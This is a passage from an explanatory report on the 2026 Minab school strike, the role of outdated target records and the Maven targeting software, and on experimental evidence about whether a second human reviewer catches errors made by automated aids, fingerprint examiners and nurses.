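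That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. It has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and in 2020 government auditors warned about long-standing problems with the system.

The analyst had examined the evidence and disagreed with the existing label, as a second checker should. The disagreement had no effect because the people choosing targets worked from another system. Unlike a spoken objection, which at least reaches whoever is in the room, a written one reaches only those who open the right file.

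If the later reviewers all started from the same label and the same old image, their errors had a common cause, and several reviews may have been little better than one. It is not publicly known how many reviews took place for the Minab strike or what each reviewer looked at.

Outdated imagery explains only part of the failure. The New York Times reported that the targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up. Carefully comparing it with older images could have revealed the separation, even if that did not prove the building was a school. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, adds that a playground and sports markings had been visible for years.

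### Did commanders know that the information was old?

Cohen wrote in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (July 2026) that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Analysts could not update everything in time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, also based on CNN's reporting.

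This is consistent with Bloomberg's finding about the analyst's note, because the commanders could have known that many entries were old without knowing that this one was wrong. The table shows what information each group reportedly had.

| Who could have checked | Evidence available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst, 2019 | Signs that the site had changed | Recorded them in an unlinked tool |
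| Later reviewers | Existing record and satellite images | Left the database entry as it was |
| Reviewers shortly before the strike | Target record, with newer images on request | Unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison |
| Senior commanders | Warnings about the age of the intelligence | Approved the strikes, according to CNN's sources |

The number of targets made checking harder. Hundreds of new locations were added to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. Bloomberg described an effort to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, which began in 2017 and took more than a year. Central Command could not have done the same for Iran in a few weeks, but it could have started with buildings near places where civilians lived or studied.

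Staff for such work were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's first large AI project, said targeting had nearly died out as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could hardly find people to fill the posts. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### What target vetting would have checked

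Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a planned target is accurate. Validation is a separate step in which a command assesses whether striking the target would serve its objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility can correctly conclude from that description that it is a lawful target, even if the building is now a school. Someone should question the description during vetting.

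Under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects, but they don't have to request vetting. The published accounts give no official reason for this. A likely reason is that a compulsory review by outside analysts could delay urgent strikes, so doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision and lets them choose how much help to request. That reason is much weaker for a fixed building that had been in the database for more than ten years.

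Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that American forces had a legal duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly failed to, so the Minab strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". What counted as feasible is disputed. Checking whether a building is a school takes little time when the school has a website, but the staff had to decide which of thousands of entries to check.

It remains unknown whether anyone vetted the Minab site. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the review included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official thought it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If the command skipped it, an obvious remedy would be to make it compulsory. If analysts vetted the site and approved it, a compulsory rule would only have required a check that had already failed,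 and the remedy would have to be better evidence.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes the usual practice for a target chosen in advance. Reviewers re-examine it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they ask for software to compare newer satellite images with older ones. This comparison is the stronger check, but it takes place only if the reviewers already have a doubt. If a record is outdated but nothing in it looks odd, they have no reason to ask for the comparison that would reveal the problem. The American rules in Iraq that sent soldiers who were in doubt to a higher commander had the same gap.

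### What part did Maven play?

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main software that American forces use to plan strikes. It combines satellite images, intelligence records and other data, and can suggest and rank targets. It uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise documents, among other tasks. According to reports cited by The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

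In March, most accounts held that the software was not at fault. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the fault lay with the people who gathered intelligence, studied satellite photographs and maintained the target lists. By their account, the military deliberately targeted the compound from a list built up over decades, and used AI mostly for unidentified or moving targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The officials thought human error was the more likely cause.

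In September, Bloomberg gave the software a larger role in its account of the unreleased inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the findings described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

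The accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. If Maven drew on the official database, it could have recommended a site that people had wrongly classified years before. The software would then have passed on a human error faster and made it look newly authoritative. A reviewer might mistake the recommendation for independent confirmation of the record it was based on.

The two sides disagree about what would have happened without Maven. Its recommendation made little difference if the compound was already certain to be on the first day's list, but if the site was one of thousands of dormant entries and Maven moved it up, the software contributed to its selection. The Pentagon has not published records of when the site entered the strike plan or what the reviewers saw on their screens, which could settle the question. Amnesty International USA notes that even Anthropic's chief executive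 said he did not know whether or how the company's software had been involved.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably right, but a human can still misidentify a target if the record, recommendation and summary they read all come from one mistaken entry.

Albergotti also reports the argument that AI probably would not have made this error, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is a fair point about what software could do, but the military had such software in February, and either nobody used it for this purpose or it did not help.

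An earlier strike gives reason to doubt that Maven can serve as a reliable second check. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in north-western Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the men inside died and the third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were civilians on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

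In that case the software did supply new information, as an independent observer should, but it detected a vehicle, which is much easier than establishing who is inside. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths in the article's title is not evidence that Maven has made it less accurate either, because the number of deaths also depends on how many strikes a force carries out, where, and under what rules.

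### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from September. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more open-source information, such as signs of civilian activity near a target. Central Command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

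Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own, and that commanders still decide. Maven also can't correct the authoritative database. If an analyst uses it to discover that a "naval facility" is a school, the analyst may prevent one strike on the school, but the database entry will stay wrong until someone changes it by hand. Until then, what happened to the note from 2019 could happen to this discovery too.

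There are no public figures on how well the new functions work. A useful test would be to plant known errors in a copy of the database, count how many errors and how many correct entries the software flags, and record what the analysts do next. Hospitals have tested AI as a second reader of medical images in broadly this way, by comparing its findings with confirmed diagnoses.

### Is software that flags inconsistencies an independent check?

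Which errors software can find depends on the data it reads. If it reads only the database that produced the target, it can find contradictions, such as two entries that give one building different uses, but not a wrong entry that is consistent with the others. The Minab entry may have been such an error, since it described a naval facility beside a real naval base.

| What the software compares with the target record | Would it have flagged the school? |
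|---|---|
| A target list copied from the same database | No |
| The date of the last update | Yes, along with every other old entry |
| The tool containing the 2019 note | Yes, if someone had linked the two |
| Recent satellite images | Probably, from the wall and playground |
| Public maps, websites and business listings | Probably, since the school appeared online |

In the earlier model, b falls as the comparison moves away from the original record. The last two comparisons are the most independent, because neither relies on an American analyst having updated anything. Some of the targeting experts Bloomberg interviewed proposed an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any mismatch. But public sources may be wrong or out of date, and an enemy could label a weapons store as a school.

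If a program receives an image labeled "naval facility" and has to judge whether the label is correct, the label may influence its answer, much as "Hind" influenced the wingman over Iraq. Designers can avoid this by having the program classify the building from the image alone and then comparing the result with the record.

A flag is useful only if people have time to review it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrongly recorded. A warning based on the age of the entry might flag all ten, along with 60% of the correct entries, for a total of about 600 flags. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 300 hours, and only one in 60 would be a real mistake. A comparison with outside sources that flagged eight of the ten errors and 5% of the correct entries would produce about 58 flags, which would take 29 hours to review, and about one in seven would be a real mistake.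 The second method misses two errors, but hurried staff might catch more with it because they could finish the reviews.

These figures are invented, but they suggest one reason commanders might have bypassed the warnings CNN describes. When a warning applies to a large part of the list, commanders can't use it to decide which entries to check first. This doesn't excuse ignoring it, since a commander who can't check the entries can still postpone the strikes that carry the greatest risk to civilians.

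If a strike can go ahead with a flag unresolved, the flag is at most a warning. If the system holds the target until an analyst has examined it, the flag works more like the lock that the Iranian launcher apparently lacked. Central Command has not disclosed which arrangement it uses. The delay from a lock would be less dangerous here than in air defence, because a building will still be there the next day, while an incoming cruise missile may hit before the review is finished.

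### The missing review after the strike

The military also reviews strikes afterwards, in a battle damage assessment that normally has three stages. The first two, which Cohen reports took less than a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

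An American official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of CNN's sources said that they could have. The general submitted the findings in April. On 19 May Cooper told lawmakers that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), but the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

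The delay does practical harm. CNN's sources said that Central Command restricted the findings from the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. The dozens of changes to Maven show that some lessons were passed on, but outsiders can't tell whether those changes address the causes the inquiry found.

### Has anyone proposed a second human review?

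In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and 46 Senate Democrats sent a similar request. In the summer about two dozen Democratic senators demanded to know what the inquiry had found and what the department was doing to prevent another such strike.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The warning applies to two approvals as much as to one. If Maven produces targets faster than a reviewer can examine them, a second reviewer working at the same speed from the same screen will add little beyond a second formal approval.

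The hearing produced no publicly known, specific proposal to have a second person verify each target. Senator Schiff's bill on autonomous weapons would probably not have required another review of the Minab site, because it was already in the target database and people appear to have approved the strike.

A real requirement might resemble the European rule on biometric identification. Two trained analysts would each use recent images and public sources to decide what a building was used for, without seeing the database label or each other's answer until both had finished. If each analyst spent half an hour on each target, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of work for the last two days before a war, but it would have been little when spread over the years in which the Minab entry went uncorrected, even though someone would have had to repeat the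 checks as buildings changed.

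## Experiments on whether two people catch automation errors

Psychologists have tested whether a second person catches the errors of an automated aid, mostly with students running simulated aircraft or chemical plants. In the best-known experiment, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. Later experiments in Berlin found that this is partly because people check less when they know someone else is checking too. But a pair can catch more errors than one person even when each member checks less, and some of these experiments were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from a second person.

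### Two people in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka points out that earlier research could support predicting that a second person would either reduce errors or increase them. People sometimes perform better with others present, but in one experiment, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

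Skitka first measured how automation affected people working alone. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every failure by glancing at the screen.

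Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Yet they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events overall, compared with 84 for students without the aid. The aid prevented many scattered errors but produced new ones where it failed. A second person relying on the same aid would likely err at the same points, which is what a high b means in the earlier model.

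The crew experiment used the same task, with 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Crews and individuals did not differ significantly in omission or commission errors. Across all conditions, they averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six each. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reached the same conclusion about crews and individuals.

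The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned that they could verify the aid's instructions made 3.84 commission errors on average, and those who learned that they must verify them made 3.31, a difference that was not significant. A third group, who learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes, made 2.59. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect, and nothing reduced omission errors. Training about bias probably helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check. When the aid gives no instruction, the person has to keep looking at the gauges even though nothing seems to be happening.

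Skitka gives no separate averages for crews and individuals. Judging from the spread of the scores, an experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of about one error out of six but could easily miss a smaller one. If the two crew members had missed events independently, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six unannounced events on average, and the experiment would very probably have detected the difference between crews and individuals. The failure to find a difference is therefore strong evidence that crew members' misses were not close to independent, but it does not rule out a modest benefit from the second person.

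The experiment also didn't test a two-person rule. The pilot could press a button without waiting for the co-pilot, who was busy with arithmetic and could prevent a commission error only by noticing it and objecting first. Requiring both to agree before the pilot acted might have reduced commission errors, but it wouldn't have helped with events that neither of them noticed.

Professional pilots made these errors too. A companion simulation at NASA Ames found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. In another simulation, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the condition they were assigned to, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer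 errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, much as several of the Vincennes's operators remembered a descent.

### Monitoring a chemical plant with a partner

The crew experiment counted errors but did not record each person's effort. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an experiment that measured effort directly, by logging every check 46 people made while supervising an automated process in a simulated chemical plant. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the process in parallel checked the automation less than those working alone and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

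Cymek and colleagues then compared a pair's combined work with one person's. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored the automation for about 48 minutes. In each of 144 monitoring trials, the automation reported the state of a reaction chamber and the action it was set to take. To check this fully, the participant had to click on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. Partners sat at separate screens and could not talk. A trial counted as checked by the team if either partner had opened both readings.

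| | Trials fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| The pair combined | 125 | 87% |
| Two people who check independently and as often as the solo group (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

Each member of a pair did about a quarter less checking than a person working alone, a statistically significant difference. But the pair together left 19 trials unchecked, compared with 32 for one person. Social loafing seems to have reduced the possible gain by about half. The difference in unchecked trials was not statistically significant, however, so chance could also explain it. The published test appears to count each pair's score twice, once for each member, which makes the evidence on teams weaker than the number of participants suggests.

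As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, while those with partners checked slightly less. Pairs had a clear lead only in the first two of twelve blocks and one later block, and the lead had almost disappeared by the end. Participants with partners didn't report lower motivation than the others, so asking operators whether they are still trying would probably not reveal a decline in checking.

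The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much participants checked the automation but not whether they detected failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that measured both. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the pair's combined performance was no better than one person's.

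Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a partner depends on how well one person performs alone. The table is for partners whose misses are independent.

| One person alone finds | Each partner finds, after a 25% drop | The pair finds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 61% |
| 70% | 52.5% | 77% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 89% |
| 98% | 73.5% | 93% |

Two loafing partners find as many failures as one diligent person when that person alone finds about 89% of them. When the solo rate is lower, the pair should still do better. If a pair does no better, either the solo rate must already be high or the partners must miss many of the same failures. Loafing therefore does the most harm where operators are already careful, because the second person has little left to catch and the first has a lot of effort to withdraw.

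When Cymek told participants that they would each learn how well they had done, they checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and pairs had an advantage over one person. Manzey and colleagues had also found that expected feedback reduced loafing. This seems at odds with the finding that extra accountability did not improve pilots' performance, but the feedback in Berlin concerned the monitoring itself, and students may have had more room to improve than professionals. Weapons systems may already collect the data needed for such feedback. The Vincennes's tapes, for example, recorded which tracks operators had selected and for how long.

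People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In a later experiment that Cymek worked on, people looked for defects after a robot had done its share of the inspection. According to The Psychologist, they looked less attentively than people working alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The researchers suggested that they looked at the items without consciously processing them, which the click counts used in the chemical plant experiments would not detect.

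### Identifying aircraft with a second opinion

In the experiments closest to weapons use, people decide whether an aircraft is friendly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

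After most answers, participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The survey described the team member as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. Because participants answered before they received the recommendation, the experiment measured how they reacted when a second source disagreed with them.

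Participants were more likely to change their answer when the task was harder or the adviser seemed better trained. The human adviser changed more answers than the AI when both were well trained, but fewer when both were still in training. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, since the advice was often right. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so many had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice.

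Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answer to match a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are based on all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates after adjusting for other differences were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

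Part of the gap could reflect skill, since the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They think military education and training with AI may explain it, but the experiment could not establish this. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools, and the cadets took it three years later.

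Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. The researchers classed 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as rejections of a correct recommendation. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include trials in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ways to combine human and AI judgements. Where it has people's first answers, it avoids this problem by counting only cases in which those answers differed from the AI's.

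Cadets gave similar weight to human and AI advisers but changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser seemed well tested. This may be the most useful result for second checks, because it suggests that a correct objection from an operator with a poor reputation might have little effect in a real crew. The experiment can't confirm this because each cadet worked alone with a scripted adviser. It also measured only commission errors, since cadets had no chance to notice a problem that the adviser had missed.

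### Groups that receive the same AI recommendation

Newer experiments have let groups discuss advice from an AI. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 small groups. Both predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that American courts have used. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

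Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that was not significant. The program was right in about 57% of the cases, so following it more closely could not have helped much. Groups followed it more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. The chat records show that discussion didn't act as a safeguard because some members took the program's prediction as their starting point, and groups that couldn't agree sometimes used it as a tiebreaker. Two operators who disagree about a track might likewise defer to the label on the display, although that label may be what misled one of them.

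Groups whose members approached the cases differently relied less on the program but were no more accurate. Relying less on a program improves accuracy only if people have better evidence to use instead.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) tested human teams that received answers from two AIs in a question-answering game. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own in more than 10% of cases. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time. In both situations, agreement made a wrong answer more persuasive, as it did when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile in 2003. Teams that were better at answering questions were not necessarily better at judging when to use the AIs.

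Two other studies used groups but can't show what the second person contributed. In *When in Doubt!* (2024), Salimzadeh and Gadiraju had 256 people work in pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes with an imperfect AI adviser. Pairs were less accurate when they had more factors to consider or when information such as the weather was uncertain. The advice improved their final choices, but nobody worked alone for comparison. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child-protection teams used an algorithm. The researchers thought deciding as a team might have contributed to the tool's success, but they could not directly compare teams with individuals.

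Studies of single reviewers give some idea of how many AI errors a second person would have to catch, but their results vary widely. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people reviewed 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Reviewers who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of rulings against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. The results may differ because reviewers in the legal study assessed specific requirements one at a time, while those in the other study were deliberately given the questions that were hardest for the AI.

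In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did. Two reviewers who both trust the AI may therefore miss the same mistakes. Pairing people with different attitudes might help, but the experiment didn't test pairs.

### How far the results apply to weapons crews

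Students may make more errors than trained operators would. The West Point results suggest this, though the cadets were future officers taking a twelve-minute survey for a small amount of course credit. They had never operated a missile battery and were not under attack. The professional pilots in the NASA simulations had experience closer to that of a weapons crew, and they still made both kinds of error.

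The aids in Skitka's experiments failed much more often than most weapons systems do. They were wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, while Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 2003 occurred among tens of thousands of friendly flights. Rarer failures probably make monitoring worse, since a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A student who has caught the aid in a mistake has a reason to watch it, but an operator may never see a false label that matters in a whole career.

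The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. A missile crew has far more reason to be careful than a student earning 15 euros, but it also works under stress and for much longer. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek said that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know that researchers are watching them. The researchers expect motivation to fall more in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and want to test this with skilled workers in real workplaces.

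In the cockpit and chemical plant experiments, both people got their information from the same instruments and automation. Neither experiment required them to record separate identifications before either could act. The results therefore apply best to two operators watching the same weapons display. They are weak evidence that a check wouldn't help if the second person had another radar, a flight plan or no knowledge of the first person's answer.

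None of these experiments used live weapons, and planting a false label on a real airliner in front of a crew ready to fire would be irresponsible. Planting false labels in a simulator is safe and takes far fewer trials than waiting for natural errors. If single operators accepted 40% of the false labels and pairs accepted 25%, about 150 planted labels for each arrangement would usually be enough to detect the difference. However, crews become suspicious after the first one or two false labels, so a realistic trial might need a hundred or more crews.

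## Second readers in fingerprint, hospital and X-ray work

Fingerprint examiners, nurses and radiologists check their colleagues' judgements every day, and researchers can often establish later who was right. Their studies measure how often a second professional repeats the first one's mistake, which armed forces seldom measure. Fingerprint examiners who don't know the first conclusion miss about one in six of the matches that the first examiner missed. A second radiologist misses about seven in ten of the cancers that the first one missed. Nurses checking a colleague's work nearly always know the first answer, and observers found no clear benefit where one hospital required double-checking.

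### Fingerprints and the blind second examiner

A latent print is a mark a finger leaves by accident, for example at a crime scene. An examiner compares it with a clean print from a known person and decides that they come from the same finger, that they don't, or that there is too little detail to tell. Professional guidelines require a second examiner to verify every match, but not the other two outcomes.

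In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs matched because they had collected the prints under controlled conditions. They chose difficult pairs, taking the non-matching ones from searches of an FBI database covering 58 million people. An average of 23 examiners judged each pair separately, so the researchers could calculate how two examiners would have done if neither knew the other's decision, without actually pairing any.

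The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or about 0.1%. Other examiners compared those six pairs about 140 times, and none declared a match. If second examiners repeated more than about 2% of false matches, there would probably have been at least one repeat, but six pairs is a small sample.

The examiner who made the mistake rated the comparison as difficult in only two of the six cases. A rule that calls for a second opinion only when the first person has doubts, like the one on the card that American soldiers carried in Iraq, might have missed the other four.

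Missed matches were much more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. The rate falls to 5.3% when the total includes matching pairs whose latent prints examiners judged too poor to compare. At that rate, two examiners would both miss a match about 0.3% of the time if their errors were independent, but the researchers estimated 0.85%. A second examiner would therefore repeat about 16% of the first one's missed matches, so b in the earlier model is about 0.11.

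Poor images caused some of the shared errors. In one pair, the known print was badly distorted, and 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded it while none found the match. Two examiners would probably agree on the wrong answer for that pair no matter how carefully a laboratory separated them, so a better print would help more than a third examiner.

In Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 72 of the examiners judged 25 of their earlier pairs again about seven months later, without knowing they had seen them before. They repeated 30% of their missed matches, while a different examiner working blind would have repeated an estimated 19%. The difference arises largely because some examiners miss far more matches than others, so a randomly chosen second examiner is likely to be more reliable than the one who erred. In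 combat, a weapons operator has no such gap in which to forget a track, so a second look by the same person would probably be much less useful.

Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, using prints from the FBI's current database, which is larger and can return closer look-alikes. Each of the 156 examiners received 80 non-matching and 20 matching pairs. The examiners did not know this proportion, according to To and Cuellar (2026) in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. False matches made up 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, and wrong exclusions made up 4.2% of responses to matching pairs. Again, no examiner repeated another's false match, but examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions, close to the earlier estimate.

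One participant made most of the false matches in the newer study. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on who took part, but the result also supports using a second examiner, since few colleagues are likely to be as error-prone.

### Brandon Mayfield and the verifiers who knew

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A database search had returned his print as one of 20 candidates. One FBI examiner declared a match. Two colleagues and a court-appointed expert then agreed, all of them knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man.

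Three people repeated a false match in this case and nobody repeated one in either blind study, but that doesn't prove that knowing the first answer caused the failure. The case is famous because the checks failed, and it is one of a very large number of searches the FBI carries out. The US Justice Department's inspector general, who reviewed the case in 2006, partly blamed the unusual similarity of the two prints, which might also have misled blind examiners.

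Spanish police made a more independent check by comparing the prints themselves. About three weeks before the arrest, they told the FBI that the prints did not match, but the FBI's examiners stood by their conclusion. Like the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab, the Spanish objection was correct but could not stop the process.

A more systematic comparison comes from firearms examiners, who judge, for example, whether a particular gun fired a bullet. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only empirical study of second checks in that field, based on real European cases. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second was blind, meaning they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. If examiners who knew it disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger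 when the first examiner had higher professional status, as is usual when a sailor checks a captain's judgement.

In real cases nobody knows for certain which examiner is right, so more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. But a checker who rarely disagrees can't correct many errors. The article calls non-blind verification worse than ineffective because it creates the impression that several examiners reached the same conclusion independently.

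A checker who knows the first answer can still often find clerical errors by repeating the step, just as a pilot's read-back can expose a mistyped coordinate. In one fingerprint training exercise, experienced participants made 61 wrong matches, of which 59 were clerical errors. Knowing the first answer does more harm when the checker has to interpret an ambiguous image.

Verifiers are also not blind if a laboratory sends them only matches, because they can tell what the first examiner concluded even when nobody says so. Ulery and colleagues therefore recommend giving verifiers a mixture of matches, exclusions and inconclusive cases. An air-defence crew would face the same problem if it asked for a second identification only after someone had called a track hostile. To keep the second operator blind, the crew would have to send ordinary friendly tracks as well.

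### What nurses do when a rule requires two of them

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and found too little evidence to conclude that it reduces errors or harm. They rated only three of the studies as good. One of those linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

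The study that found no significant link was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Its results are more encouraging than the lack of significance suggests. Of those assigned to double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those assigned to check alone, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Nurses also found both errors more often when the second check was independent than when it was primed.

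The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce. But it argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, found that nurses rarely carry out such checks. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital, where policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

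| Check on the doses that required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

Under the rule, a second nurse reliably took part in the check but almost never assessed the dose independently. Double-checking these doses had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval is wide, partly because so few doses went without a full check, and it includes a worthwhile benefit. Only 36 checks were independent, far too few to show whether independence helps.

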